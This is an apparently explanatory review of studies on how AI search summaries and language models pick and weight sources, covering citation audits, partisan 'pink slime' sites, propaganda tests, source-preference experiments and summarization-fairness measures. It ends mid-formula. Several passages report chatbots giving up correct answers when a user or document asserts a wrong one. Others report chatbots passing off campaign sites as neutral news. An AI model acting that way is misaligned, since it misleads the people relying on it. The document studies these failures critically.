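Huang and colleagues also counted cautious words, such as "maybe" and "perhaps". These made up 2.5% of GPT-4o-mini's words when it answered without searching, 1.5% when it searched, and 1.0% of the words in Google's overviews. Words of certainty, such as "always" and "never", were also rarer with search, but the drop was proportionally smaller, so the ratio of certain to cautious words rose from 0.39 to 0.49 in both search systems. Answers from the search systems were therefore less cautious, but not more emphatic.

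Only the 40% figure isolates the effect of search, because it compares one model with itself. The 60% figure compares products from two companies, and Google's overviews use a different model and a much terser style.

Both figures are comparisons with answers written without sources, so neither shows that a summary removed hedges that were in its sources. Some of the decline may be an improvement, since a model that has looked up who sang a song has no reason to write "perhaps". If a page about adult autism says that a therapy may help some people and the summary says that it helps, the summary overstates the source's claim, but a word count over whole answers cannot detect that.

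### Citing a source and using it

A summary may link to a page but use little of its content. To measure this, Huang and colleagues took 1,100 questions per system and split each answer into single factual statements, about 15 or 16 per answer. A second model then estimated how strongly the passages of each cited page supported those statements. The researchers compared each page's score with the average for all the pages cited in the same answer. The main gaps for Google's overviews were as follows.

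| Kind of cited page | Difference from the average cited page, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Encyclopedias | +5.0 |
| Long pages (over 800 words) | +4.6 |
| Highly subjective pages | −3.2 |
| Government pages | −3.5 |
| Pages with a negative tone | −13.8 |
| Short pages (under 200 words) | −17.7 |
| Social media and forums | −22.1 |

The average page cited in an overview scored about 45% on this measure, so a gap of 22 points suggests that a typical forum page contributed about half as much as the other pages cited with it. Encyclopedias gained, although they were already among the most cited sources. Government pages lost slightly, so Google's overviews did not simply favor official sources.

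With search, GPT-4o-mini showed some of the same tendencies. Encyclopedias gained 2.2 points, government pages lost 4.2, and short pages lost 13.4. A page's tone made no significant difference.

Length may account for part of the forum gap, since forum posts are often short and the study did not compare forum pages with other pages of the same length. Khan Academy, a mainstream educational site, had an even larger shortfall in the overviews, at 31 points, though that figure rests on only 21 pages. Measurement error is also possible, because the researchers could not download every cited page and used software designed to extract a page's main article, which may miss the replies in a forum thread.

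The two systems would lose a forum user's view at different stages. GPT-4o-mini's answers rarely cited forums, so a reader could notice their absence from the source list. Google's overviews do link to the forum, and a reader may assume that the text reflects what it says. Few readers check the sources; Huang and colleagues mention a 2025 Pew Research Center study in which people clicked a source inside an AI Overview on only 1% of visits to pages with an overview.

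All of these figures come from fairly old technology and mostly uncontroversial questions. The questions date from about 2018, and their most common words include "world", "India" and "name". GPT-4o-mini is a small model, and several generations of newer models have surpassed it. Huang and colleagues sent the Google searches from one location in the United States. Pew Research Center's *Google announces changes to Search* (2026) describes a redesign, announced in May, that sometimes gives users an interactive AI interface instead of a list of links.

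### Health and political searches

The largest recent count for health covers 50,807 searches in German and comes from SE Ranking, a company that sells search-marketing tools. Search Engine Journal's *Google Health AI Overviews Cite YouTube More Than Any Hospital Site* reports that Google's AI Overviews appeared on more than 82% of the searches and cited YouTube more often than any other site. YouTube still made up only 4.43% of references, while sources that SE Ranking classed as trusted medical ones made up about 34%, according to Particle.news' *Study Says YouTube Leads Sources in Google's AI Health Summaries*. Academic journals and government health institutions together made up about 1%, according to eWeek's *YouTube Leads Google AI Overviews Citations for Health Queries*.

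Google replied that 96% of the 25 most-cited videos came from medical channels, such as those of hospitals and clinics. Twenty-five videos are few in a sample of this size, but the reply does point to a weakness in counting citations by site. A YouTube link may lead to a hospital's lecture or a patient's diary, so the site's name alone doesn't show whose framing the summary used.

Researchers have studied political searches more. Shir Weinbrand of Queensland University of Technology examined more than 17,000 Google results for political and news searches in Australia between April and June 2025. Nearly half had an AI Overview, although Google had suggested that it would limit the feature for hard news (ADM+S Centre, *Google AI search summaries vary across political and news searches, study finds*, 2026). Summaries about political issues were longer and more structured than those about political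 news, and often lacked prominent links in the text. For some searches, especially those about politicians and sensitive topics, Google displayed only a notice that no overview was available, without explanation.

Weinbrand mapped the format of the overviews, not the mix of sources behind them. Format still affects framing, because a claim with no link beside it reads as the search engine's own. When the parties to an issue dispute its causes and remedies, a long explanation without inline links makes it hard to recognize that the framing came from a source.

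In AI search summaries about a Swiss vote, 78 links accounted for more than half of about 940,000 citations. The vote, in June 2026, was on a proposal to keep Switzerland's population below 10 million. Supporters called it the "sustainability initiative" and opponents called it the "chaos initiative", so a voter who searched for either name was already using one side's framing. Hertweck's *Restricted (Over)view* describes how researchers from AlgorithmWatch CH and the University of Zurich collected the 47,728 summaries by searching Google and Bing for both names, and for neutral ones, twice a day for about two months.

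Some of that concentration comes from the method. The project ran 192,976 searches with only 456 queries, so each query was repeated more than 400 times and often led to the same pages. Still, 78 links are very few for 456 queries in five languages. According to Renascence, AlgorithmWatch found a similarly narrow range of sources in a separate audit of 4,480 election searches, and some of the overviews favored one framing over another.

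### Campaign sites that look like local news

A group that wants its frame in a summary can publish pages for chatbots to find. In the United States, political organizations run "pink slime" sites, which imitate independent local newspapers. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, tested how often chatbots cite these sites. Its analysts published the results in Politico in September 2026 as *"Pink Slime" Is Infecting AI Chatbots Ahead of the Midterms*, and Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) reprints long extracts.

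The analysts chose 12 pink slime sites, six left-leaning and six right-leaning. They wrote questions based on candidates and issues the sites had recently covered, then put the questions to seven chatbots. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one of the sites. In 7.7%, the answer itself cited only pink slime sites, although the list at the end included other sources. Only one answer mentioned that a source was partisan.

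The analysts built the questions from the sites' own coverage, which made the sites unusually likely to match, so the 48.2% figure does not apply to election questions in general. The ranking of the chatbots, from 70.8% for ChatGPT to 29.2% for Grok, is based on 24 answers each, so a single answer moves a score by about four points. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%, but the analysts think this may simply reflect how much more often the left-leaning sites publish. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the result. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) points out that the company sells a browser extension that displays its source ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

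Those objections concern how often chatbots cite the sites, but they do not explain why 80 of the 81 answers that cited one failed to mention its politics. This omission is a clear case of an inherited frame, since the reader gets a campaign's account of its candidate under a newspaper's name.

A month later, a reporter for the American broadcaster NPR found the same problem without using NewsGuard's list of sites. For *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, Huo (2026) asked ChatGPT which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability. At the top of its answer, ChatGPT credited the Democrat Sean McCann with the "most detailed published affordability plan" and cited the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, which had published 16 stories, all about McCann. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), ChatGPT cited sites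 from the same network in 19 responses, about half of those in the test. Huo reports that Google's products avoided promoting the sites, so searching the web does not inevitably lead to this failure.

### When the sources are false

Chatbots did better on claims that somebody had already checked. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories that China, Iran, Russia or their allies had spread, and wrote two questions about each, one neutral ("did this happen?") and one that assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?"). They put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and to the main search engines.

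The chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. To count as a debunking, an answer had to reject the falsehood at the start, analyze it accurately and reach the right conclusion. Overall, the AI summaries in Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo debunked the stories more than half the time, but less often than the chatbots. Google's summaries usually succeeded, while Bing's usually failed. Ordinary search results left a falsehood completely unchallenged less often than the AI summaries did, but more often than the chatbots did.

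The comparison slightly favored ordinary search results, because a page of links failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically. One good article among ten was enough to pass, even if nobody would have clicked on it. This makes the chatbots' lead over ordinary search more impressive and the summaries' shortfall less serious. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the answers marked as failures gave useful context and links.

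Some answers named the interest behind a claim, which almost none did in the pink slime audit. When asked about a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT noted that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. Other answers put the warning where few readers would see it. Meta AI repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

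The supply of good sources may explain much of the difference between the two tests. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR about a working paper that found AI tools give inaccurate information more often when dubious sources are common and reliable ones are scarce. NewsGuard had fact-checked all 15 propaganda stories, but a little-known candidate in a local race may have hardly any coverage except the campaign's own.

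As with the propaganda stories, a search for the claim that vaccines cause autism will turn up plenty of reliable pages that refute it. But a system that rejects the claim may still adopt one side's framing of autism, as either a disorder or a difference.

### First-person accounts

The results suggest that people who write about their own condition are at a disadvantage at several stages. The autistic adult's passage, for example, is under 50 words long, subjective, and partly negative ("By Friday I can barely speak"). If it appeared as a forum post, it would belong to four of the groups that Google's overviews used less than average. The four gaps overlap, so adding them up would exaggerate the effect. GPT-4o-mini would be unlikely to cite the post.

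Huang and colleagues found low use of forum pages, and of short, negative and subjective pages, for general questions. Inferring that first-person accounts are also used little assumes that most such accounts appear on forums and social media. That is plausible, but people also describe their lives in blogs, memoirs, videos and charities' newsletters. The inference also assumes that the forum pages in the study resemble testimony, but many may have been ordinary answers to factual questions, such as a Quora reply about a Bible verse. Nobody in these studies asked a question like "what is it like to be autistic at work?", which might lead a search system to favor forums.

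The evidence about training data is even more indirect. Stranisci and colleagues looked at mentions of gender and regional origin, not disability, and a text that mentions a group may not be written by one of its members. The 16 sentences that their annotators would have kept as first-person testimony show that filters or guardrails can catch such writing, but they are too few to show how often this happens.

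A first-person view can also reach a summary indirectly, through a magazine feature or encyclopedia entry that quotes it, but by then a journalist or editor has already framed it. The magazine passage about Daniel, for example, contains no hint of what he thinks about having autism. A system that cited the feature would appear to include an autistic person's experience, even though it used nothing an autistic person wrote.

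## Which source a model believes when sources conflict

When the documents given to a model conflict, its answer often follows only one of them. If the answer follows a health agency's page rather than a forum post, the reason may be the agency's name, but the page's text may also be more detailed or closer to the question. Researchers separate the two explanations by changing the source's name while keeping the text the same, or the reverse.

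### Varying the text

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) varied the text and left out the web addresses. They collected real web pages that gave opposite answers to contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. A model read one passage from each side and answered yes or no. A passage's win rate was the share of its pairings in which the model gave that passage's answer.

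Relevance to the question mattered most. In four of the five models (all except GPT-4), passages closer in meaning to the question clearly won more often. When Wan and colleagues edited the passages, adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral, which people tend to find credible, either made no difference or lowered the win rate. Adding an opening line saying that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially.

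Those models are several generations old, but the finding suggests that clinical wording, which helps a page get retrieved, can also make the model more likely to rely on that page when it answers. The model could therefore pass over the autistic adult's passage without any bias against its author.

### Varying the source

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, did the reverse, keeping the text fixed and changing the name attached to it. They used 373 fictional people, buildings, products and other entities, so no model could know the answers from training. Each entity had a table of attributes. To create a conflict, the researchers copied the table and changed one value to an equally plausible one, which gave 7,440 pairs. In one pair, the tables differ only in the date of birth of a woman called Sarah Kim, which is October 15, 1986 in one and August 14, 1987 in the other.

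The sources were also fictional. They included government offices such as the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights", newspapers in made-up towns, private people with common American names, and social media users such as @GrantedMortal7505. Using invented newspapers separates the effect of the source being a newspaper from the effects of a real paper's politics and reputation.

Thirteen open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, answered each question by choosing A or B. They came from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families and had between 3 and 72 billion parameters. The researchers read off the probability of each answer and didn't ask for an explanation. They first rescaled the probabilities of the two answers to add up to 1:

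P(A) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

The source preference is the change in this number when the sources' names appear:

SP = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources)

Suppose that with no sources named, a model gives answer A a probability of 0.468 and answer B 0.432, with the remaining 0.10 on irrelevant words. Support for A is then 0.468 / 0.90 = 0.52. When the software attributes table A to a civil registry and table B to a social media user, support for A rises to 0.71. The preference is 0.71 − 0.52 = +0.19, or 19 percentage points in favor of the registry.

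Subtracting the first number removes any bias the model had toward the value itself. Many models also favor either the first or the second table, so the researchers showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results. "Preference" here means only that a name makes an answer more probable, not necessarily that the model chooses it. If the probability rises from 0.20 to 0.39, the preference is also +0.19, but the model would still choose B.

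### Institutions first, individuals last

The combined ranking from the 13 models put government first, newspapers second, and private people and social media users tied for last. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution, government and newspapers, above both kinds of individual. The combined ranking stayed the same when Schuster and colleagues reworded the instructions or changed the answer labels.

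All the models also tended to favor the newspaper with the larger circulation and the social media user with more followers. To check that the models weren't just reacting to a bigger number, the researchers presented the circulation figures as article IDs, and the preference disappeared.

Personal characteristics mattered much less. Most models slightly favored women, older people and people with academic titles such as "Dr."

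The models seldom declined to choose. A further test gave them a third option, "Can't be answered", which was the sensible reply when two equally plausible tables came with no sources. Seven of the 13 models gave this option a probability below 4%, with or without sources. Only two, both from the Qwen family, ever gave it a probability above 50%, and naming the sources raised that probability for one and lowered it for the other.

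Asking a model which source it trusts is not a reliable way to find out which one it will believe when sources conflict. Schuster and colleagues asked models directly about 15 contrasts between sources, for a total of 195 combinations of model and contrast. In 139 of them, the stated preference had the same direction as the model's behavior but was stronger. In 38, the stated preference was significantly opposed to the behavior.

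### Repetition

The order did not hold when a weak source's claim appeared twice. The researchers set a government office against social media users in three ways and measured how far the preference moved from its level in a one-against-one conflict.

| What the model read, besides one government table | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| The same table twice, from two different users | 33.9 points |
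| One table that names both users | 6.2 points |
| The same table twice, from the same user | 30.0 points |

The models favored the social media claim when the table appeared twice, even if both copies came from a single user. They still favored the government's claim when two users agreed but the table appeared only once. The number of copies therefore mattered far more than the number of users. Hearing the same stranger repeat a claim adds no new information, but psychologists have found that repetition makes statements seem truer to people as well.

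Telling the models in the prompt not to let repetition influence their choice helped somewhat, but it fully restored the original order only for the largest Llama.

Schuster and colleagues then tried further training on Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models. They made a copy and trained it to give the same probabilities as the frozen original. The loss, which training tries to minimize, has two parts:

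L = 0.2 × D(original on plain input, copy on plain input) + 0.8 × D(original on plain input, copy on repeated input)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The first part keeps the copy's ordinary behavior unchanged. The second makes it respond to a repeated table as the original would if the table appeared once. Training used newspapers and private people as sources. The test used government offices and social media users, which the copy had not seen in training.

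This worked fairly well when combined with a prompt to consider the sources' credibility. In conflicts between a government table and an unsourced one, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55. The model also lost part of its original preference for the government, keeping 72.5% of it as it fell from 29.6 points to 21.5. In conflicts between the government and social media users, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2, while the preference for the government rose from 3.4 points to 9.1.

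The training may have a second drawback. Afterward, two users with separate tables had an effect closer to that of two users named on one table, which was small even before the training. This protects against one person posting the same claim many times. But if several patients independently report the same side effect, their agreement is evidence, and a model with this training might give it too little weight.

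The method also preserves the original model's ranking of sources, good or bad. Schuster and colleagues don't present that ranking as ideal. They point out that institutions often reproduce inequalities of race and gender, and that marginalized people can be more credible than institutions on those subjects.

### Publishers with a reputation

Real publishers have reputations that can affect a model's judgment. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models pairs of equivalent news stories attributed to different outlets and asked which story had higher journalistic standards. They ran similar tests with research journals and online shops. Larger models generally had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences largely agreed on the ranking.

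The preferences depended on the subject. When models chose papers for a seminar, they picked those labeled *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96% of comparisons if the topic was health, but in 19% if it was computer vision. The preferences also depended on how the source's name was written. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name, but 53% of the time under its X handle, @apfactcheck.

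Khan and colleagues then tested models on real articles from AllSides, a site that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same events. For each of 3,855 events, a model chose one of three articles. Most models favored left-leaning and centrist outlets, and swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles they chose. Models chose right-leaning articles more often when those articles carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet, so part of the apparent political preference was for the publisher rather than the content. Telling the models not to favor any source made little difference and sometimes strengthened the skew.

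A publisher's good reputation can be useful evidence, but favoring that publisher is a mistake when it overrides better content. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by having 12 models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.7-Flash, search the web for products, hotels and research papers. They compared pairs of results in which one result met one fewer of the user's requirements. When the weaker result came from a site the model favored and the better one from a site it disfavored, the model chose the weaker result 68% of the time. When the sites were swapped, it chose the weaker result 2% of the time. Both figures are medians and count only cases in which the model chose exactly one of the two results.

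The better sites may also have had better descriptions, so Song and colleagues swapped the site names on pairs of equally suitable results. Models chose the same text more often under a favored name, by 9 to 21 percentage points for research papers and 19 to 65 points for products.

They also showed how training can create such a preference. They trained three small models to choose the better of two products, and in 80% of the examples the better one was labeled with the same invented shop's name. Afterward, the models chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time even when both products were equally good. When the names were balanced in training, the figure stayed at about 50%. If official documents usually support the right answer in a model's training data, the model could learn to rely on a government label in the same way, although neither study traced the source of the government preference.

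The effect was stronger when information was missing. When a user asked for a low price and neither description gave one, models sometimes reasoned that the favored shop was usually cheap. Adding the same suitable price to both descriptions reduced the favored shop's share by 3 to 28 points, depending on the model.

### Documents against the user

In a conversation, one of the conflicting sources may be the user. Someone might write "I'm autistic, and this isn't how it works for me" while the system retrieves a clinical page. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, tested a simpler version of this conflict with 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama and Qwen3 families. The models answered multiple-choice questions about common sense and arithmetic while a user, a document or both asserted a right or wrong answer.

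The researchers estimated how strongly the user's assertions and the document's assertions each affected the odds of a correct answer. They divided the user's influence by the document's, so a ratio below 1 means that documents counted for more. The ratio was below 1 in 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set, with an average of 0.895. Training after the first stage made models favor documents more. In the Llama family, the average ratio fell from 1.19 to 0.85.

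This preference is modest, and it nearly vanished when the assertions sounded more natural. The average ratios on the two question sets were 0.85 and 0.84 when the assertions were bare statements of the answer, and 0.97 and 0.99 when they were claims written to fit the question's context.

The larger problem was that most models gave way to both documents and users. When a model had the right answer, it kept that answer on average only 31% of the time if a document asserted a wrong one, and 41% of the time if a user did. Li and colleagues could train models to resist, but this also made them harder to correct. One Qwen3 model went from keeping 18% of its right answers to keeping 67%, while its acceptance of valid corrections fell from 92% to 65%.

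### Why government pages can still lose out in search

Government sources came first in the experiment with invented tables, but the search summaries described earlier used government pages slightly less than the average page they cited. The two results measure different things. In the experiment, the model had to choose between two tables of equal length and relevance, so the source's name could determine the choice. A search summary draws on several pages that may well agree, and its use of each page is measured by how much the page's text supports the answer.

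Suppose a health agency and an encyclopedia give the same figure for how common autism is, but the encyclopedia adds three plain sentences that answer the user's question. The summary will probably resemble the encyclopedia more, even if the model would have used the agency's figure had the two differed. This fits the finding that models tend to favor relevant passages, but it is only a likely explanation. The systems also used different models, and nobody has run both tests on the same model.

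### A clinician, a patient and a newspaper

A model might retrieve three figures for the typical wait for an adult autism assessment at one clinic: six months from the public health agency, two years from a newspaper and three years from a patient's forum post. The experiments suggest that the model would tend to favor the agency's figure, then the newspaper's, then the patient's. If several retrieved pages repeated the patient's figure, the model might favor that figure instead. A clinician writing under a personal name would have much less of an advantage than the agency, because the models treated a "Dr." as only slightly more credible than other people.

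The closest medical evidence points the same way, though it doesn't separate the effect of the source from that of the claim. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) describes a study in *The Lancet Digital Health* in which 20 models accepted almost 47% of false medical claims in hospital discharge notes and 9% of those in Reddit posts. Researchers had inserted one invented recommendation into each real discharge note, such as drinking cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed esophagus (Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*). The Reddit posts contained common health myths, which models may have seen debunked many times in training.

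The invented tables also differ from a patient's testimony. A civil registry exists to record dates of birth, while the private people in the experiment had no stated connection to Sarah Kim. An autistic adult describing a working week is more like Sarah Kim giving her own date of birth. Schuster and colleagues did not test that case, so their ranking shows only how models treat a stranger's claim about someone else. If a medical journal loses its advantage when the topic is computer vision, it might also lose some of that advantage when the question is what office work feels like.

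These experiments are even less direct evidence about conflicts between frames. The three invented passages on adult autism are compatible, so a model doesn't have to choose between them. A preference for the manual might instead affect which claim the summary presents as fact, which it attributes to somebody, and which it puts first. Summaries A and B differed in these ways, but none of the experiments measured such differences.

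The AllSides test comes closest to measuring framing, because articles about the same event can agree on the facts but differ in emphasis. The publisher's name changed which article the model chose. But the model had to pick one of three articles, while a summary can combine them.

In a simple, direct test, researchers could attribute the same sentence, such as "Noise and harsh lighting exhaust many autistic adults at work", to a psychiatric association in half the prompts and to an autistic adult in the other half. They could then count how often the model's summaries omit the sentence, state it as fact or report it as opinion.

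Repetition may affect which frame a model adopts more than the order of sources does. Health websites often reuse the wording of diagnostic manuals, so a search could return five pages that use the phrase "persistent deficits" and one that attributes the difficulties to the office. If models respond to repeated wording as they did to repeated tables, the clinical frame would benefit from repetition as well as from the authority of its sources. But the experiment repeated whole tables word for word, and real pages paraphrase, so the effect on an ordinary summary could be much weaker.

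## What a fair share of a summary is

Suppose a search on adult autism returns six clinical pages, three press articles and one post by an autistic adult. Anyone who complains that a summary of these results neglects the post is assuming some rule for how much of the summary the post should get. Researchers have proposed several such rules, and the post's share depends on which one is used.

Under proportional representation, each group of sources gets space according to its number of documents, so the post gets a tenth of the summary. Equal Coverage requires that a document from any group be equally likely to support a given statement in the summary, however many documents each group has. Coverage Parity applies to many summaries taken together, so one summary may favor clinicians and the next patients, as long as no group is underrepresented on average.

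Early research mostly used the proportional rule. In *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) called it ratio fairness. They contrasted it with equal fairness, which gives every group the same amount of space however many documents it has, and they let users set any other target. They tested nine models against the proportional rule on six collections of texts, from restaurant reviews to Supreme Court arguments. A summary failed if any group's share of it was less than 80% of that group's share of the source.

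About 75% of GPT-4's summaries of Amazon reviews failed a strict test, in which a summary failed if it underrepresented any one of the five star ratings. Summaries written by people failed 92% to 95% of the time, depending on how the researchers matched words to star ratings. GPT-3.5's summaries failed 68% to 93% of the time, and did slightly worse than the human ones under one of the three matching methods. Human summaries fail too often to serve as the standard of fairness.

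### Matching statements to sources

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, introduced Equal Coverage and Coverage Parity. Both depend on matching a summary's statements to its sources, a method that Huang and colleagues later borrowed for their audit of search systems. GPT-3.5 splits the summary into single statements, and a smaller model, RoBERTa-large, estimates the probability that a document supports each one. Three details affect the scores:

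- GPT-3.5 removes reported speech such as "the documents say".
- If two statements imply each other with a probability above 0.95, the software keeps only one.
- The software cuts each document into chunks of up to 100 words, and a document's score for a statement is the score of its best chunk.

A group's coverage, pₖ, is the average score over all its documents and all the statements. The overall coverage, p̄, is the same average over every document in the set. With K groups, Equal Coverage is the average distance between the two:

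EC = (1/K) Σₖ |p̄ − pₖ|

A score of 0 means that all groups have the same coverage, and a higher score means a less even summary.

For the audit, Huang and colleagues simplified the formula by treating every cited source as a group of its own. Suppose a summary cites one clinical, one press and one first-person source, with coverage of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. The mean is 0.4, and the sources differ from it by 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, so

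EC = (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.2

This is slightly less even than the average Google overview in the audit, which scored 0.177. The score would be the same if the clinical source had 0.1 and the first-person source had 0.6, so it measures how uneven a summary is but not which source got less space. It also doesn't measure whether a source deserved more space, as Huang and colleagues point out.

Scoring a document by its best-matching chunk favors long documents, which have more chances to match. When Huang and colleagues instead averaged over the chunks for a subsample of their questions, the shortfall of short pages in Google's overviews shrank from 21.7 percentage points to 1.1. Much of the apparent disadvantage of short pages may come from the scoring method. But averaging gives a low score to a long page that supports a statement in only one passage.

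The measure would probably also give the invented summaries A and B about the same score. They differ mainly in order, which doesn't affect the score, and in attribution, some of which GPT-3.5 removes when it splits the sentences.

### Fairness over many summaries

Coverage Parity starts from the difference between one document's coverage and the overall coverage of its set, c(d) = p(d) − p̄. It averages these differences over all of a group's documents in all the sets, and only then removes the minus signs:

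CP = (1/K) Σₖ |average of c(d) over the documents in group k|

In the summary above, the clinical, press and first-person sources differ from the mean by +0.2, +0.1 and −0.3. If a second summary has the opposite differences, each group's differences average 0 and CP is 0. If the second summary repeats the first, CP is 0.2. Each summary has an EC of 0.2 in both cases.

A company that checks its product for systematic bias needs Coverage Parity, because Equal Coverage doesn't show whether uneven coverage is random or consistently favors the same groups. But a reader may see only one summary, and if it leaves out autistic adults, a second summary that leaves out clinicians doesn't correct that for the reader.

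### Ten documents that repeat one point

Suppose ten health sites say only that autism involves deficits in social communication, and an autistic adult writes in an eleventh document that noisy offices are exhausting. A summary with both statements reports everything in the documents. Each document supports one of the two statements, so both groups have coverage of 0.5 and EC is 0.

The same summary is unfair under proportional counting, because the health sites supplied 10 of the 11 documents but got only half the space. A proportional summary would need ten statements from the health sites for the one from the adult. The health sites make only one point between them, so the summary would have to repeat it or drop the adult's.

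Copies are common in real collections. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 had a near-copy at another outlet. Most of the copies came from news agencies, shared ownership or syndication. The copy-detection software missed all 200 articles that a model had reworded, so removing copies before counting would leave many paraphrases in.

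Proportional counting lacks what voting theory calls "independence of clones", the property that adding a near-duplicate of an option never changes the result. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) gives the example of a group choosing a restaurant, where someone argues that the two floors of the Chinese restaurant should count as separate options. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (2026) extends the principle to messages by making near-copies share weight, so that a cluster of them cannot crowd out a very different opinion.

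Ten people who reach the same view independently are not clones, however, and a reader may want to know there are ten of them. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) argue in *Generative Social Choice* that when nine people hold an opinion and one holds the opposite, giving both opinions equal space can be highly misleading. Under their rule, a like-minded group can claim a statement of *c* words if it has at least *c* × *n* / *B* members, where *n* is the number of people and *B* is the total number of words. With 50 people and 100 words, a 20-word statement requires a group of at least ten.

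Li and colleagues respond to this kind of worry by saying that a summary can give the numbers in words, such as "most" and "a few", and doesn't have to show them by how much space it gives each view. That seems right for documents that inform the reader, since ten pages that make one point need only one sentence. The proportional rule suits consultations better, where every text is one person's view and the purpose is to learn how many people hold it.

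### What the measures found

Li and colleagues had 13 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, summarize 300 sets of documents from each of five collections. Most models favored one group in every collection, but the kind of group varied.

| Collection | Usually over-represented | Usually under-represented |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | Negative | Positive |
| Tweets, by political leaning | Left | Center |
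| News articles, by political leaning | Right | Left |
| Tweets for or against a target | For | Against |
| News articles for or against a claim | Against | For |

A model that leaned left on tweets and right on news had no fixed political bias in its summaries. The leanings were small, with Coverage Parity below 0.04 for every model and collection. Individual summaries were much less balanced. For example, the models' Equal Coverage averaged 0.11 to 0.14 on news articles about disputed claims.

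Which model was fairest depends on the measure. Gemma2-27B had the best overall score on Equal Coverage, and Llama2-70B had the best on Coverage Parity. The paper's abstract names Claude 3 Sonnet as the fairest, though it came third on Equal Coverage and second on Coverage Parity. Sonnet has the best average of the two scores, which may be the basis for that claim.

Sentences picked at random from the documents matched or beat the best model on Equal Coverage, where lower is better, in all five collections. This probably reflects a limitation of the measure more than a weakness of the models. If no document supports anything in a summary, every group has a coverage of 0 and the summary gets a perfect score of 0. A low score therefore means little unless the overall coverage is reasonably high.

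Human judges preferred Equal Coverage to proportional representation, but their instructions favored it. Li and colleagues chose 25 summaries of Amazon reviews on which the two measures disagreed, and the judges agreed with Equal Coverage on 17. They told the judges to work out what share of the distinct positive opinions and what share of the distinct negative opinions each summary mentioned, and to call the summary fair if the two shares were about equal. This is close to the definition of Equal Coverage, so the result shows that the formula captures its inventors' idea of fairness, but not that other people share that idea.

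### Larger models and fairness

The model families Li and colleagues tested mostly became fairer with size. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi reported a less regular pattern in *When Bigger Isn't Better* (April 2026). They built FairNews, a collection of 742 articles about 181 events, each covered by left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They then had thirteen open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, summarize the articles about each event.

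The researchers scored the summaries on five measures:

- neutralization, the share of sentences with a neutral tone
- equal fairness, the gap between the political leanings with the most and the fewest sentences
- ratio fairness, the distance between the mix of leanings in the summary and in the articles
- entity coverage, the share of the people, places and organizations in the articles that the summary mentions
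- entity sentiment, the change in attitude toward the most frequently mentioned of these

No model did well on all five. Medium-sized models, such as Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3 8B, had the best balance within their families, and the largest models were not consistently fairer.

Models that did well on equal fairness tended to do badly on ratio fairness. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, had the second-best score on equal fairness and the worst on ratio fairness. This can't be entirely due to the inherent trade-off the researchers describe, because 75 of the events have exactly one article from each leaning, which makes equal space and proportional space the same target. Part of the conflict may come from the scoring, since a classifier labels every sentence for equal fairness but evaluates the summary as a whole for ratio fairness.

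When the models received equal numbers of articles from each leaning, the classifier rated only 4% to 22% of the summary content as centrist, rather than a third. The summaries may underrepresent centrist reporting, or the classifier may rarely recognize it. The leaning labels add some uncertainty too, because they describe outlets rather than individual articles.

Prompting the models to be fair had mixed effects. A prompt with step-by-step guidelines worked most consistently, but the fairness prompts lowered entity coverage in all three families, so the summaries mentioned fewer of the people and organizations involved. None of the prompts improved entity sentiment much. All these models are now well behind the best ones, and FairNews included no commercial models, so its findings on model size may not hold for current products.

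### Training a model to be fairer

Training has worked better than prompting. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi, 2025) describes FairPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse summaries. The model first summarizes a set of documents, and the software finds the groups with the most and the least coverage. It then removes a few documents from one of these groups and has the model write a new summary, and does the same for the other group. Of the three summaries, the one with the lowest Equal Coverage score is the good example and the one with the highest is the bad example. Training makes the model more likely to write the good summary and less likely to write the bad one.

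FairPO also gives more weight to examples that correct the model's habits. For each group *k*, the weight of a good example is

w = 2 / (1 + (O/U)^(C/τ))

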